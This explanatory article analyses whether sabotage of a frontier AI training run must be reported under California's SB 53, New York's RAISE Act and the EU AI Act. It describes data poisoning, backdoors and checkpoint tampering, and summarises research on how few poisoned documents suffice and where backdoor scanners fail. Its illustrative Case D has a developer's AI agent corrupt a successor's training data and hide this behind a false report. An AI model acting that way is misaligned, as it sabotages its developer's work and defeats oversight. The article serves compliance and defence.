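# Must a tampered AI training run be reported? Incident definitions in California, New York and the EU

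## Training runs, tampering and the three reporting laws

California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws requiring companies that build the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents to government. California's statute, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU duty comes from the AI Act, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce against these companies since 2 August 2026. Each law defines the kind of event that must be reported, which the two states call a "critical safety incident" and the EU calls a "serious incident".

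Someone can interfere with an AI model while its developer is still training it, well before the finished model could harm the public by, for example, carrying out a cyberattack. An aggrieved employee might corrupt the computation, or a stranger might plant misleading text where the developer will collect it. *Tampering* means any unauthorised interference with the data, code, settings or weights of a model in training. If the developer notices in time, nobody outside the company suffers, but the developer may still have lost months of work and a great deal of money. It also has to decide, sometimes within days, whether it must tell anyone.

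### What a training run consists of

A large AI model is, at bottom, a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that set those numbers. The training program gives the model a batch of text, has it predict what comes next and measures the error. For every weight it then works out the gradient, which indicates how a small change in that weight would change the error. Finally it moves each weight a short step in the direction that reduces the error:

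new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The program repeats this step with a new batch each time, an enormous number of times. Developers usually add a later phase in which they adjust the weights using hand-picked examples or scores for the model's behaviour. Real runs use a more elaborate rule, but this simple version shows where a tamperer can get in. The data and the code determine the gradient, the settings fix the learning rate, the machines do the arithmetic, and the old weight comes from the previous step or, after a crash, from a saved file.

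Data is the part of a training run that outsiders can reach without breaking into anything. Developers gather much of their text from the public web, so anyone who publishes pages has some chance of getting material into a run. *Data poisoning* means placing material there so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. A poisoner may want to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, a model might write sound software for everyone except users who mention a certain company. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the tests do not contain the trigger. In Case B, an illustrative example, an outsider poisons public web pages and the developer finds the resulting backdoor in an audit before release. An employee could have done the same more precisely by adding files to the collection or loosening the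 filter that screens it.

AI agents, meaning models that operate software over many steps with little supervision, can do this too. Developers can use them to clean data or write training examples for the next model. In Case D, also illustrative, the developer's own agent corrupts a successor model's training data and conceals the tampering.

The training code is large, and much of it comes from open-source libraries that outsiders maintain. An employee can slip in a change that scrambles one batch in every thousand, and an outsider can try the same thing through a library that the developer installs. An AI agent that writes code for the developer doesn't need to break in, because it already has permission to change the files. The word "unauthorised" is ambiguous in these cases, because the employee and the agent were allowed to edit the code but not to sabotage it.

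Tampering with the settings that the code reads before it starts, such as the learning rate, the mix of data sources or the batch size, leaves much less evidence. A learning rate slightly too high can make a run unstable, but runs also become unstable for innocent reasons, so an investigator who finds a bad value still has to work out whether it was a mistake. Tampering with settings effectively takes close knowledge of the run, which points to an insider, an agent, or an intruder who has had access for a while.

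A training run also depends on thousands of specialised chips working in step throughout. Someone with administrative access can stop jobs, slow the network or alter the software on a few machines so that they return wrong results. Outsiders first have to break into the cluster or the company that rents it out. Chips sometimes return wrong results on their own, so sabotage can be mistaken for a hardware fault.

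Because machines fail, the program regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights at that moment, and restarts from the latest one after a crash. Altering a checkpoint before a restart therefore alters every weight computed from it afterwards. In Case C, an intruder enters the computing cluster and changes a checkpoint, and an integrity check catches the change. Such a check typically computes a hash, a short string derived from the file, and compares it with the hash recorded when the program saved the file. Changing even one number in the file will almost certainly change its hash. The check offers little protection if the intruder could also rewrite the recorded hash.

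The finished weights are also just files. An intruder can copy them, which the statutes call exfiltration, or change them and put them back.

Someone can corrupt a model by editing a checkpoint, which changes the weights directly. They can also poison the training data or adjust a setting, in which case the developer's own program, running as intended, changes the weights. The resulting model could be equally bad either way, but a legal definition that mentions weights and not data may treat the two events differently.

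The loss also grows the longer tampering goes undetected, because each step of training builds on the last. Suppose an employee secretly corrupts a 90-day, $600 million run on day 20 and the developer finds out on day 40 (Case A). If spending is even, the run costs about $6.7 million a day. A developer that returns to a clean checkpoint from day 20 loses about $133 million. Without a clean checkpoint, it loses everything spent up to day 40, about $267 million. None of this is *external harm*, which means death, injury or loss to people, property or services outside the developer.

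### The three laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who have trained or begun to train a model above a very high threshold of computing power (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, unofficial copy). They report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose online portal also takes reports from the public (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*).

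In the law's opening section, the legislature found that incident reporting allows monitoring of AI's effects after deployment and helps the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. These findings do not mention sabotage of an unfinished model, but they are background. The law's later definition of an incident determines what a developer must report.

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes that lawmakers would make later. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026 (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the earlier article and replaced it with a new one. The definition of a reportable incident also changed, so commentary from 2025 may describe the earlier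 definition.

New York's reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state opened the office's portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and the largest developers must register there by 1 January. The Attorney General, Letitia James, handles enforcement and announced a unit for it on 17 November, as Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports.

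The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 55 binds providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models with broad uses. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities". *Recital 115*, on the European Commission's website, helps explain the Act but is not binding by itself. It refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", so it is not clear that the EU duty starts only at release. Under the recital, providers should also protect weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, which are most of the parts listed above.

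Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or fine anyone (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026 it can do all three, and it can also demand documents and obtain access to models, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer that decided not to report a tampered run may therefore have to show the Commission its records later.

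The Digital Omnibus, the EU's proposal to postpone some of its AI rules, concerned high-risk AI systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the proposal was still under negotiation, noted that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains how a provider can meet Article 55 of the Act, including the duty to report. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still report. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for the Code and that Meta had refused to sign. CSET also wrote that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. That looks slightly too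 strong, because Article 55 lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance but uses the word "presumption" only for formal European standards.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice |
| Passed | Signed 29 September 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025; final text signed 27 March 2026 | Act adopted in 2024; Code published 10 July 2025 |
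| Binds | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

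Law firms disagree about how far the American laws fit together. Crowell & Moring sees a de facto national standard in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, whose SB 315 also starts in 2027. Wiley Rein describes New York's law as another unique state standard. On what counts as an incident, Crowell & Moring's view is more accurate for California and New York, because the two statutes now define a critical safety incident in the same four clauses. An event that qualifies in California should therefore qualify in New York, but companies have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York.

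For now, developers have little beyond the wording of these clauses to guide them, and examples of how regulators apply them will be slow to appear. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The requirement to produce anonymised summaries starts on 1 January 2027 for California's Office of Emergency Services and a year later for New York's office.

### How to read a definition

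A reporting duty requires someone to tell a certain body, by a certain time, that a certain kind of event has happened. Nearly all the difficulty lies in defining the event. A definition can have up to four elements. Suppose a pharmacy must report any theft of a controlled medicine by an employee that leaves a patient without treatment. The act is theft, the actor is an employee, the object is a controlled medicine, and the result is a patient without treatment.

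Each element of the rule excludes some events. If a burglar takes the medicine at night, the pharmacy doesn't have to report it, because the actor is wrong. If an employee empties the till, the object is wrong. If an employee steals the medicine but the pharmacist restocks the shelf before any patient arrives, the result is missing. The regulator might still want to know about that last theft, since the next one could end differently, and the rule would cover it if its final six words were removed.

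Many definitions leave out an element. A definition that names no actor, for example, covers both employees and intruders. Some definitions require harm that has already happened, while others require only an increase in risk. The second kind is harder to apply, because a developer has to judge how much the risk rose when no harm occurred. The wording that links the act to the result also matters, because an act may not have caused the harm that followed it.

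An employee tampers with the run in Case A, an outsider in Cases B and C, and a model in Case D. The outsider in Case B never enters the developer's systems, while the one in Case C breaks in and alters the weights. A definition based on what models do will treat Case D very differently from Case A, even if the damage to the two runs is identical. In all four cases, no one outside the developer has died, been injured or lost anything. Does tampering without such harm meet any of the definitions in the three laws?

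## Facts to establish after a tampered run

Whether a tampered run must be reported depends on facts that a developer rarely has at the start. An investigation usually begins with a symptom, such as a measured error that jumps overnight, a file whose hash no longer matches, or a model that behaves oddly in an audit. The investigator then has to establish who acted, what they touched, whether they had permission, when they did it, when the developer noticed, whether anyone used the model, and what happened as a result. Each of these facts helps determine whether the incident meets at least one of the legal definitions.

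In California and New York, a critical safety incident takes one of four forms. AGORA's copy of the California statute lists them. Three require harm: death or bodily injury after someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authority; death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model; and harm from a *catastrophic risk* that has come true. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, through listed conduct such as evading its developer's control. The fourth form, the *deception clause*, requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

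The EU's Code of Practice sets its deadlines based on the outcomes a model's involvement has led to, directly or indirectly. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches, according to the copy published as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### The four cases

In Case A, the developer plans 3×10^26 arithmetic operations at a constant rate over the 90 days. The employee secretly changes the training code on day 20, and a colleague finds the change on day 40. Returning to the clean checkpoint from day 20 discards about 6.7×10^25 operations, which used $133 million of the $600 million budget. If the developer restarts at once, the run ends on day 110 and costs about $733 million in total.

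In Case B, the developer's software collects the outsider's poisoned pages along with a vast number of ordinary ones, and training runs normally. The auditor then finds that a certain phrase makes the model misbehave.

The intruder in Case C enters the cluster with stolen credentials. The integrity check detects the altered checkpoint before the training program next restarts from it. The developer restores an untouched copy and loses little beyond the cost of investigating.

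The agent in Case D has the job of preparing training data for the successor model. It hides the corruption in that data by reporting that it did the work as instructed, until an engineer notices that the data and the report don't match.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Employee | Outsider | Intruder | Developer's AI agent |
| What they touched | Training code | Web pages that became training data | Weights in a checkpoint | Training data |
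| Permission | To edit the code, not to sabotage it | Needed none to publish a page | None | To edit the data, not to corrupt it |
| When the developer knew | Day 40, 20 days after the change | At an audit after training | At the next integrity check | After the agent's false report |
| Use or release | Neither | Audit only | Neither | Agent in internal use, successor unfinished |
| What followed | $133 million of lost work | Cost of repairing or retraining the model | Cost of investigating | Cost of rebuilding the data |

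### Who acted

The states' clause on weights doesn't specify who must have acted. The deception clause covers only what a model does, so an investigator who can't tell whether a person or an AI agent corrupted the data can't tell whether that clause is relevant.

An account name is weak evidence of who tampered with a run, because an intruder with stolen credentials looks like an employee in the logs, and an agent may work under the account of the engineer who started it. In Case D the investigator needs the agent's instructions as well as a record of its actions, because an employee may have told it to corrupt the data. That would make the event much more like Case A, with the agent as the employee's tool.

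The investigator also has to find out whether the agent was being tested, since the deception clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. Passing earlier tests doesn't prove that the agent wasn't deceptive in this run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

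Under the Code, the difference between an employee and an AI agent matters less for security. Its glossary defines insider threats as hostile operations "by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, so the employee in Case A and the agent in Case D both fit the definition.

At least one public allegation resembles Case A. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former doctoral intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, over alleged code tampering in June and July 2024, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company blamed the intern's dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources and said official projects were unaffected. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) notes that the former intern did not immediately respond to messages. Marketing-Interactive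 reported that ByteDance confirmed serious violations but denied online claims that the disruption involved more than 8,000 graphics processors.

### What they touched, and whether they had permission

The states define a model weight much as engineers do, so the definition excludes training data, code and settings. Someone alters the weights directly only in Case C. In the other cases, the investigator should record step by step how the interference reached the weights, because a lawyer needs those facts to judge whether an indirect change counts as a "modification" of the weights.

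The Code's definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage. In Case C, the developer should therefore establish whether the intruder read or copied the checkpoint before changing it, even if the developer has since restored the file.

Neither state law defines "unauthorized", so it is unclear whether the clause on weights covers the employee in Case A, who had permission to edit the code. Sabotage is more naturally read as unauthorised, but a developer needs to keep the underlying evidence rather than rely on a label in its own incident file. That means keeping records of the employee's access rights, the task they were working on, any review of the change, and the company's rules about who could approve it.

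In Case D, the evidence about authorisation is the wording of the agent's task and the permissions attached to it. Authorisation is hard to apply to Case B, because the outsider needed no permission to publish a web page and the developer's own software collected it.

### When it happened, and when the developer knew

An investigator needs at least two dates, including the date of the tampering. That date determines which checkpoints are clean. It may also affect coverage, since the run in Case A would pass 10^26 operations, the states' threshold for a frontier model, on day 30.

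The reporting period starts on the date of discovery, which can be hard to establish. An engineer might notice a strange error on day 33, suspect a colleague on day 37 and find the altered code on day 40. California counts from discovery of the incident. New York, in the text published by the State Senate, counts from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred, or from the point at which it learns enough for a reasonable belief that one has. A developer that records only the day its lawyers reached a conclusion may have left out the date that started the period. It should keep a dated account of who knew what, including suspicions that turned out to be wrong.

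### Whether anyone used the model, and what followed

Both states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside firm mainly for evaluation doesn't count, so the audit in Case B would not be deployment even if an outside firm carried it out. However, the definition of a critical safety incident doesn't require deployment, and the states' reporting forms must record whether the incident was associated with internal use.

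Internal use of a tampered model can have effects outside the company. If employees in Case B had used the model to write software for customers before the audit, the investigator would have to trace that software as well as the model. The investigator would also have to trace any model trained on data that the corrupted model wrote, because deleting the corrupted model would leave the other in place.

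The last fact to establish is whether the tampering caused harm, which three of the state clauses require. The investigator should look for deaths, injuries and damage outside the developer, and then for evidence connecting them to the tampering. The state clauses describe this connection as "results in", "resulting from" and "causing", while the Code includes harm to which a model's involvement led indirectly. If there was no harm, the developer should record what could have happened. The Code calls a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but didn't a "near miss", and it lists patterns of near misses among the information that may belong in a report about a later incident.

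For the deception clause, the investigator has to ask what the corrupted data would have taught the successor in Case D. Data that taught it to evade monitoring would be much stronger evidence of catastrophic risk than data that only made it worse at arithmetic.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

Case B, in which a stranger alters a huge model by publishing a few web pages, may look far-fetched. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents such an attack would need in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per weight. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount.

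The researchers tried to plant a crude backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models. They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and treated an increase above 50 as a sign of noticeable damage.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or about one in 620,000. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison.

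In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training a model of 6.9 billion weights from a halfway checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The number also mattered more when they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on selected examples), even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

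These results don't show that 250 pages would compromise a commercial model. The study tested only a few simple behaviours, and it did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. The training runs were also much smaller than the one in Case A. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the largest model in the study took about 2×10^22 operations, about 1/15,000 as many as the run in Case A. Still, the finding removes the easiest reason for dismissing Case B, which is that a few hundred pages would have no effect among so much other data.

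It also leaves the investigator with very little to look for. Filters don't help much, judging by *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a study of models that handle both text and images. A gibberish scanner flagged 70% of prompts whose trigger was made of look-alike characters, but only 4–6% of those whose trigger was an inserted word.

### Searching the finished model

If the poisoned pages are too rare to find, an investigator can examine the model instead. Microsoft researchers built a scanner that has a suspect model generate text freely, since it may reproduce a trigger it memorised in training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. Those models had 270 million to 14 billion weights, and the analysis concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier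 checkpoint.

The scanner also works less well when the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 passages that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test, with about 800 backdoored models built from six existing ones of between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. It assumes that an investigator has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data, no clean version of the model and no certainty that anyone poisoned it. The auditor in Case B is in a similar position, but a real auditor may not know what misbehaviour to expect either.

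The simplest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. That result overstates how well the method would work in an investigation, because the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates. An investigator can't be sure the candidates include the trigger, and can't try every possible phrase of several words. Three methods that tried to construct the trigger automatically never recovered it.

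A search can also mislead when it finds a string that triggers misbehaviour, because the automatic methods found other such strings that nobody had planted. In one model, 97% of the random candidates were enough to make it label harmful requests as safe. Hughes and colleagues could discard most of these false leads by also measuring how each candidate affected the link between the input and the weights responsible for the behaviour. A hit on its own shows only that someone can provoke the behaviour. This matters for a legal file because an ordinary weakness involves no tampering.

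Some poisoning works without a trigger. One of the *ToxScreen* backdoors made models speak negatively of a particular person whenever that person came up. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that methods which reconstruct triggers cannot apply to such poisoning. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that nobody interfered with a model.

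### How the facts go missing

Investigators often have nothing to compare a damaged model with, because no developer trains a second $600 million model just for comparison. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoors shifted scores on a test of truthfulness by up to 10 percentage points while scores on other tests barely moved. Such a shift could be a useful warning sign, but they could see it only because they had also trained matching clean models.

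Earlier checkpoints can stand in for a clean model only if they are clean themselves. *BackFlush* (2026) criticises a detection method that tracks how weights drift between checkpoints, because it treats poisoning from early in training as normal. In Case A the developer could replay part of the run from a checkpoint it trusts and check whether the weights match. One day of replay would cost about $6.7 million at the original rate. The replay would work only if the developer had kept the exact code, settings and data order.

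Even a proven discrepancy may be a bug. The same faulty line can come from an employee trying to improve the code or from one trying to ruin it. Better evidence of sabotage is that someone bypassed review, disguised the edit, or restored the fault after a colleague had fixed it. Intent isn't a separate element of the states' clause on weights, but it affects whether a change was "unauthorized", since a developer authorises its engineers to make changes that sometimes go wrong. The investigator should keep the innocent explanation open until the evidence rules it out, especially because a named employee may lose their job.

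Logs are the obvious way to settle the matter, but an insider may control them. The employee in Case A might have administrative rights over the machines that store them. In Case D, the agent's summary of its own work is part of the deception. A developer needs a copy of the logs that neither the staff on the run nor their agents can edit, and has to set it up before anything goes wrong.

Developers also delete old checkpoints because they take up a lot of storage. An imprecise date for the sabotage then becomes expensive. If the surviving records in Case A showed only that the sabotage happened between day 15 and day 20, the developer would have to return to day 15 and lose 25 days of work, worth about $167 million.

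A recital in the Code warns that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider learns of a serious incident. Signatories commit to tracking this information beforehand and keeping it for at least five years. If they lack some of the required facts when they report, they record that in the report. California and New York let developers amend a report when they learn more, so a developer can file before it knows the exact day of the tampering.

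## Whether the developer and the unfinished model are covered

A developer can then check whether the reporting laws cover it and the damaged model. All three laws classify models mainly by the number of operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) used to train them. A model still in training has used only part of its planned total, so a model sabotaged on day 20 may not yet have reached the count at which the law applies.

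### The states' threshold

Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Foundation models are trained on broad data, produce general output and have a wide range of uses. The law would not cover a model that only forecasts the weather, however many operations its training used.

The definition of a frontier developer also covers a company that has started training but has not yet reached the computing threshold. A frontier developer is someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The text published by the New York State Senate has the same wording. A start-up that plans a run of 3×10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of that run, even if it has never trained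 a large model before.

The definition of a frontier model does not include the words "intends to use". This matters because both states require reports only of incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". The four clauses that define a critical safety incident also depend on a frontier model, either directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Case A, day by day

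The run in Case A uses about 3.33×10^24 operations a day.

| Day | Operations so far | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The run starts |
| 3 | 10^25 | The run reaches the EU threshold |
| 20 | 6.7×10^25 | The employee changes the code |
| 30 | 10^26 | The run reaches the states' threshold |
| 40 | 1.3×10^26 | A colleague finds the change |
| 90 | 3×10^26 | Planned end of the run |

The company was a frontier developer throughout. Its model had reached two-thirds of the states' threshold when the employee made the change, and was a third above the threshold when the colleague found it.

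When the developer resumes from the clean checkpoint on day 40, the count of training operations also drops to 6.7×10^25 and will not reach 10^26 until day 50. That shouldn't affect the reporting duty, because the incident happened to the corrupted model that the developer discarded. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the duty by deleting the corrupted model.

### Whether the incident pertains to a frontier model

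A developer that doesn't want to report can argue from the words "was trained". On day 20, nobody had trained this model with more than 10^26 operations, so the employee damaged an ordinary foundation model. The legislature included "intends to use" in the definition of the developer but not in the neighbouring definition of the model, and a court could treat the omission as deliberate. California's statute also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models, so the legislature evidently expected some incidents to fall outside the reporting requirement. On a stricter version of this argument, a model "was trained" only when training ends, which would exclude Case A even on day 89.

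The argument for coverage starts from the definition of the developer, which refers to "initiating" the training of a frontier model. Nobody could do that if a model became a frontier model only after using 10^26 operations, so the definition makes sense only if the term includes a model on course to pass that threshold. Otherwise, a company in its first large run would be a frontier developer without a frontier model, and its duty to report incidents would apply to nothing for weeks.

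Other provisions fit this broader reading. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a company's "development" of a frontier model. In New York, a large developer may not "develop" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. That rule would come too late if it applied only to models that had already passed the threshold. California's act also provides that it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

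New York's text has no such instruction, which slightly weakens the case for coverage there. But it also lacks California's clause on voluntary reports, which removes one argument for the narrow reading. That argument is weak anyway, because on the broader reading the clause would still be useful for models that their developers never meant to train past 10^26 operations.

The broader reading is stronger in both states, though no court has settled the point. Case A barely depends on it, because the employee's code kept distorting the weights after day 20, and from day 30 to day 40 the model had already used more than 10^26 operations. The incident would fall outside the law only on the strict reading that training must be finished.

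If the colleague had found the change on day 25, at 8.3×10^25 operations, the developer's duty would depend on the broader reading. The same is true of Case C if the intruder altered an early checkpoint and the integrity check caught it before the run continued. An investigator should therefore record the operation count when the tampering occurred and when it was discovered, and keep documents that show the planned total.

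Case B is simpler because the developer had finished training before the audit. If the total exceeded 10^26 operations, the model is a frontier model even though nobody has released it. Case D involves two models. The deception clause applies to the model that does the deceiving, so the relevant operation count is the agent's. If the developer ran its agent on a model trained with 5×10^25 operations, the clause would not cover the agent, however large the successor was going to be.

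### Fine-tuning and models built on other models

Both states count the computing power used in the main training run plus any that the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training on scores given to the model's behaviour) or "other material modifications" of an existing foundation model. If a developer trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and later uses 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26, so the result is a frontier model even though neither phase reached the threshold alone. Someone who tampers with the second phase may therefore be tampering with a frontier model, even if that phase is small.

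The wording is less clear when one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it. If a small firm downloads a model that took 3×10^26 operations to train and briefly fine-tunes it, a literal count of operations includes the original run. The firm would then have trained a frontier model and would have to report incidents. The legislatures may not have intended this, but neither statute has a rule to prevent it.

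The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb that a company modifying someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in Case A, that would be 10^26 operations. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 operations, about as much as the run in Case A uses in one day.

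### The revenue line

A frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York originally defined large developers by computing power but switched to California's revenue test when it amended its law, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison of the two statutes.

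Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but those with enough revenue to count as large developers have additional duties. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders and outsiders. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In New York, they must also provide the disclosure statement and pay a share of the state office's running costs. Only large developers face the statutes' penalties for failing to report an incident.

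The test can give odd results because it uses the previous year's revenue and ignores spending. A company earning $300 million a year could spend $600 million on the run in Case A and still not count as large. If its revenue rose to $2 billion in 2027, it would become large in 2028. For a small laboratory controlled by a big company, the test includes the whole group's revenue.

### Where the model is

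New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A model in training is not yet available to third parties, so coverage will usually depend on "developed" or "operating", which the statute does not define. A team in Manhattan that prepares data for the run would probably be enough, since part of the development would be in New York. If all the staff and machines were in California and Texas, the law probably would not cover the sabotage in Case A.

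California's SB 53 has no express territorial limit, and Morrison Foerster concludes that it may apply to developers outside the state. A developer with no presence in California therefore can't safely assume that it is exempt. The act doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between the developer and a federal agency.

New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. A university that trained a model to sell might not qualify, and the exemption doesn't mention universities elsewhere. Empire AI, a consortium for shared research computing in New York, is exempt too. California has no academic exemption, so a university there that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to file the same incident reports as a company.

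### The EU's threshold and the duty to notify

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's and New York's. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The run in Case A passes that threshold after three days. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. A provider may try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but under the Commission's guidelines its duties continue while the Commission decides.

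A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies reserve computing power before a large run, so the guidelines call for estimating the total in advance. The developer in Case A planned to use 30 times the threshold and would have known this before day 0. If it meant to sell the model in the EU, it should have notified the Commission before the employee changed the code.

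The notification must give the estimated total to two significant figures, and the guidelines allow an error of up to 30%. The notification would also be useful evidence in the United States, because a developer that told the Commission it would use 3.0×10^26 operations would find it hard to claim in California that it never intended to exceed 10^26.

The Commission's guidelines are more specific than the state laws about which operations count. The provider includes computing power used to generate private training data, even for samples it discards. It can leave out purely diagnostic work, so replaying part of a run to look for tampering would not add to the total. It can also leave out failed experiments whose only benefit was what its researchers learned. The guidelines don't mention sabotaged work, but their general rule is to count whatever contributed to the model's capabilities. The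 20 days that the developer discards in Case A contributed nothing to the finished model.

### A model not yet on the EU market

The duty to notify the Commission can cover an unfinished model, but it is less certain that the developer also owes the duties in Article 55, including incident reporting, before it releases the model.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities, and includes all later development by the same provider, before and after release. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout. It must meet the duties for systemic-risk models as soon as the model qualifies as one, which happens when the model meets the compute threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. On this view, the developer in Case A has been under Article 55 since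 day 3.

Several provisions of the Act suggest that an unfinished model is not covered. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply at all to "research, testing or development activity" before release. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of business, for example through a download or a cloud service, so training it does not count. Recital 97 supports both readings. It says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, but also that the definition should not cover models used only for research and development before release.

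The best answer to these exclusions is the notification duty in Article 52. It applies as soon as a provider learns that a model *will* meet the threshold, usually before training is complete. If Article 2(8) removed everything before release from the Act, early notification would have almost no purpose. However, this shows only that notification starts early, and the duty to report incidents could still start at release.

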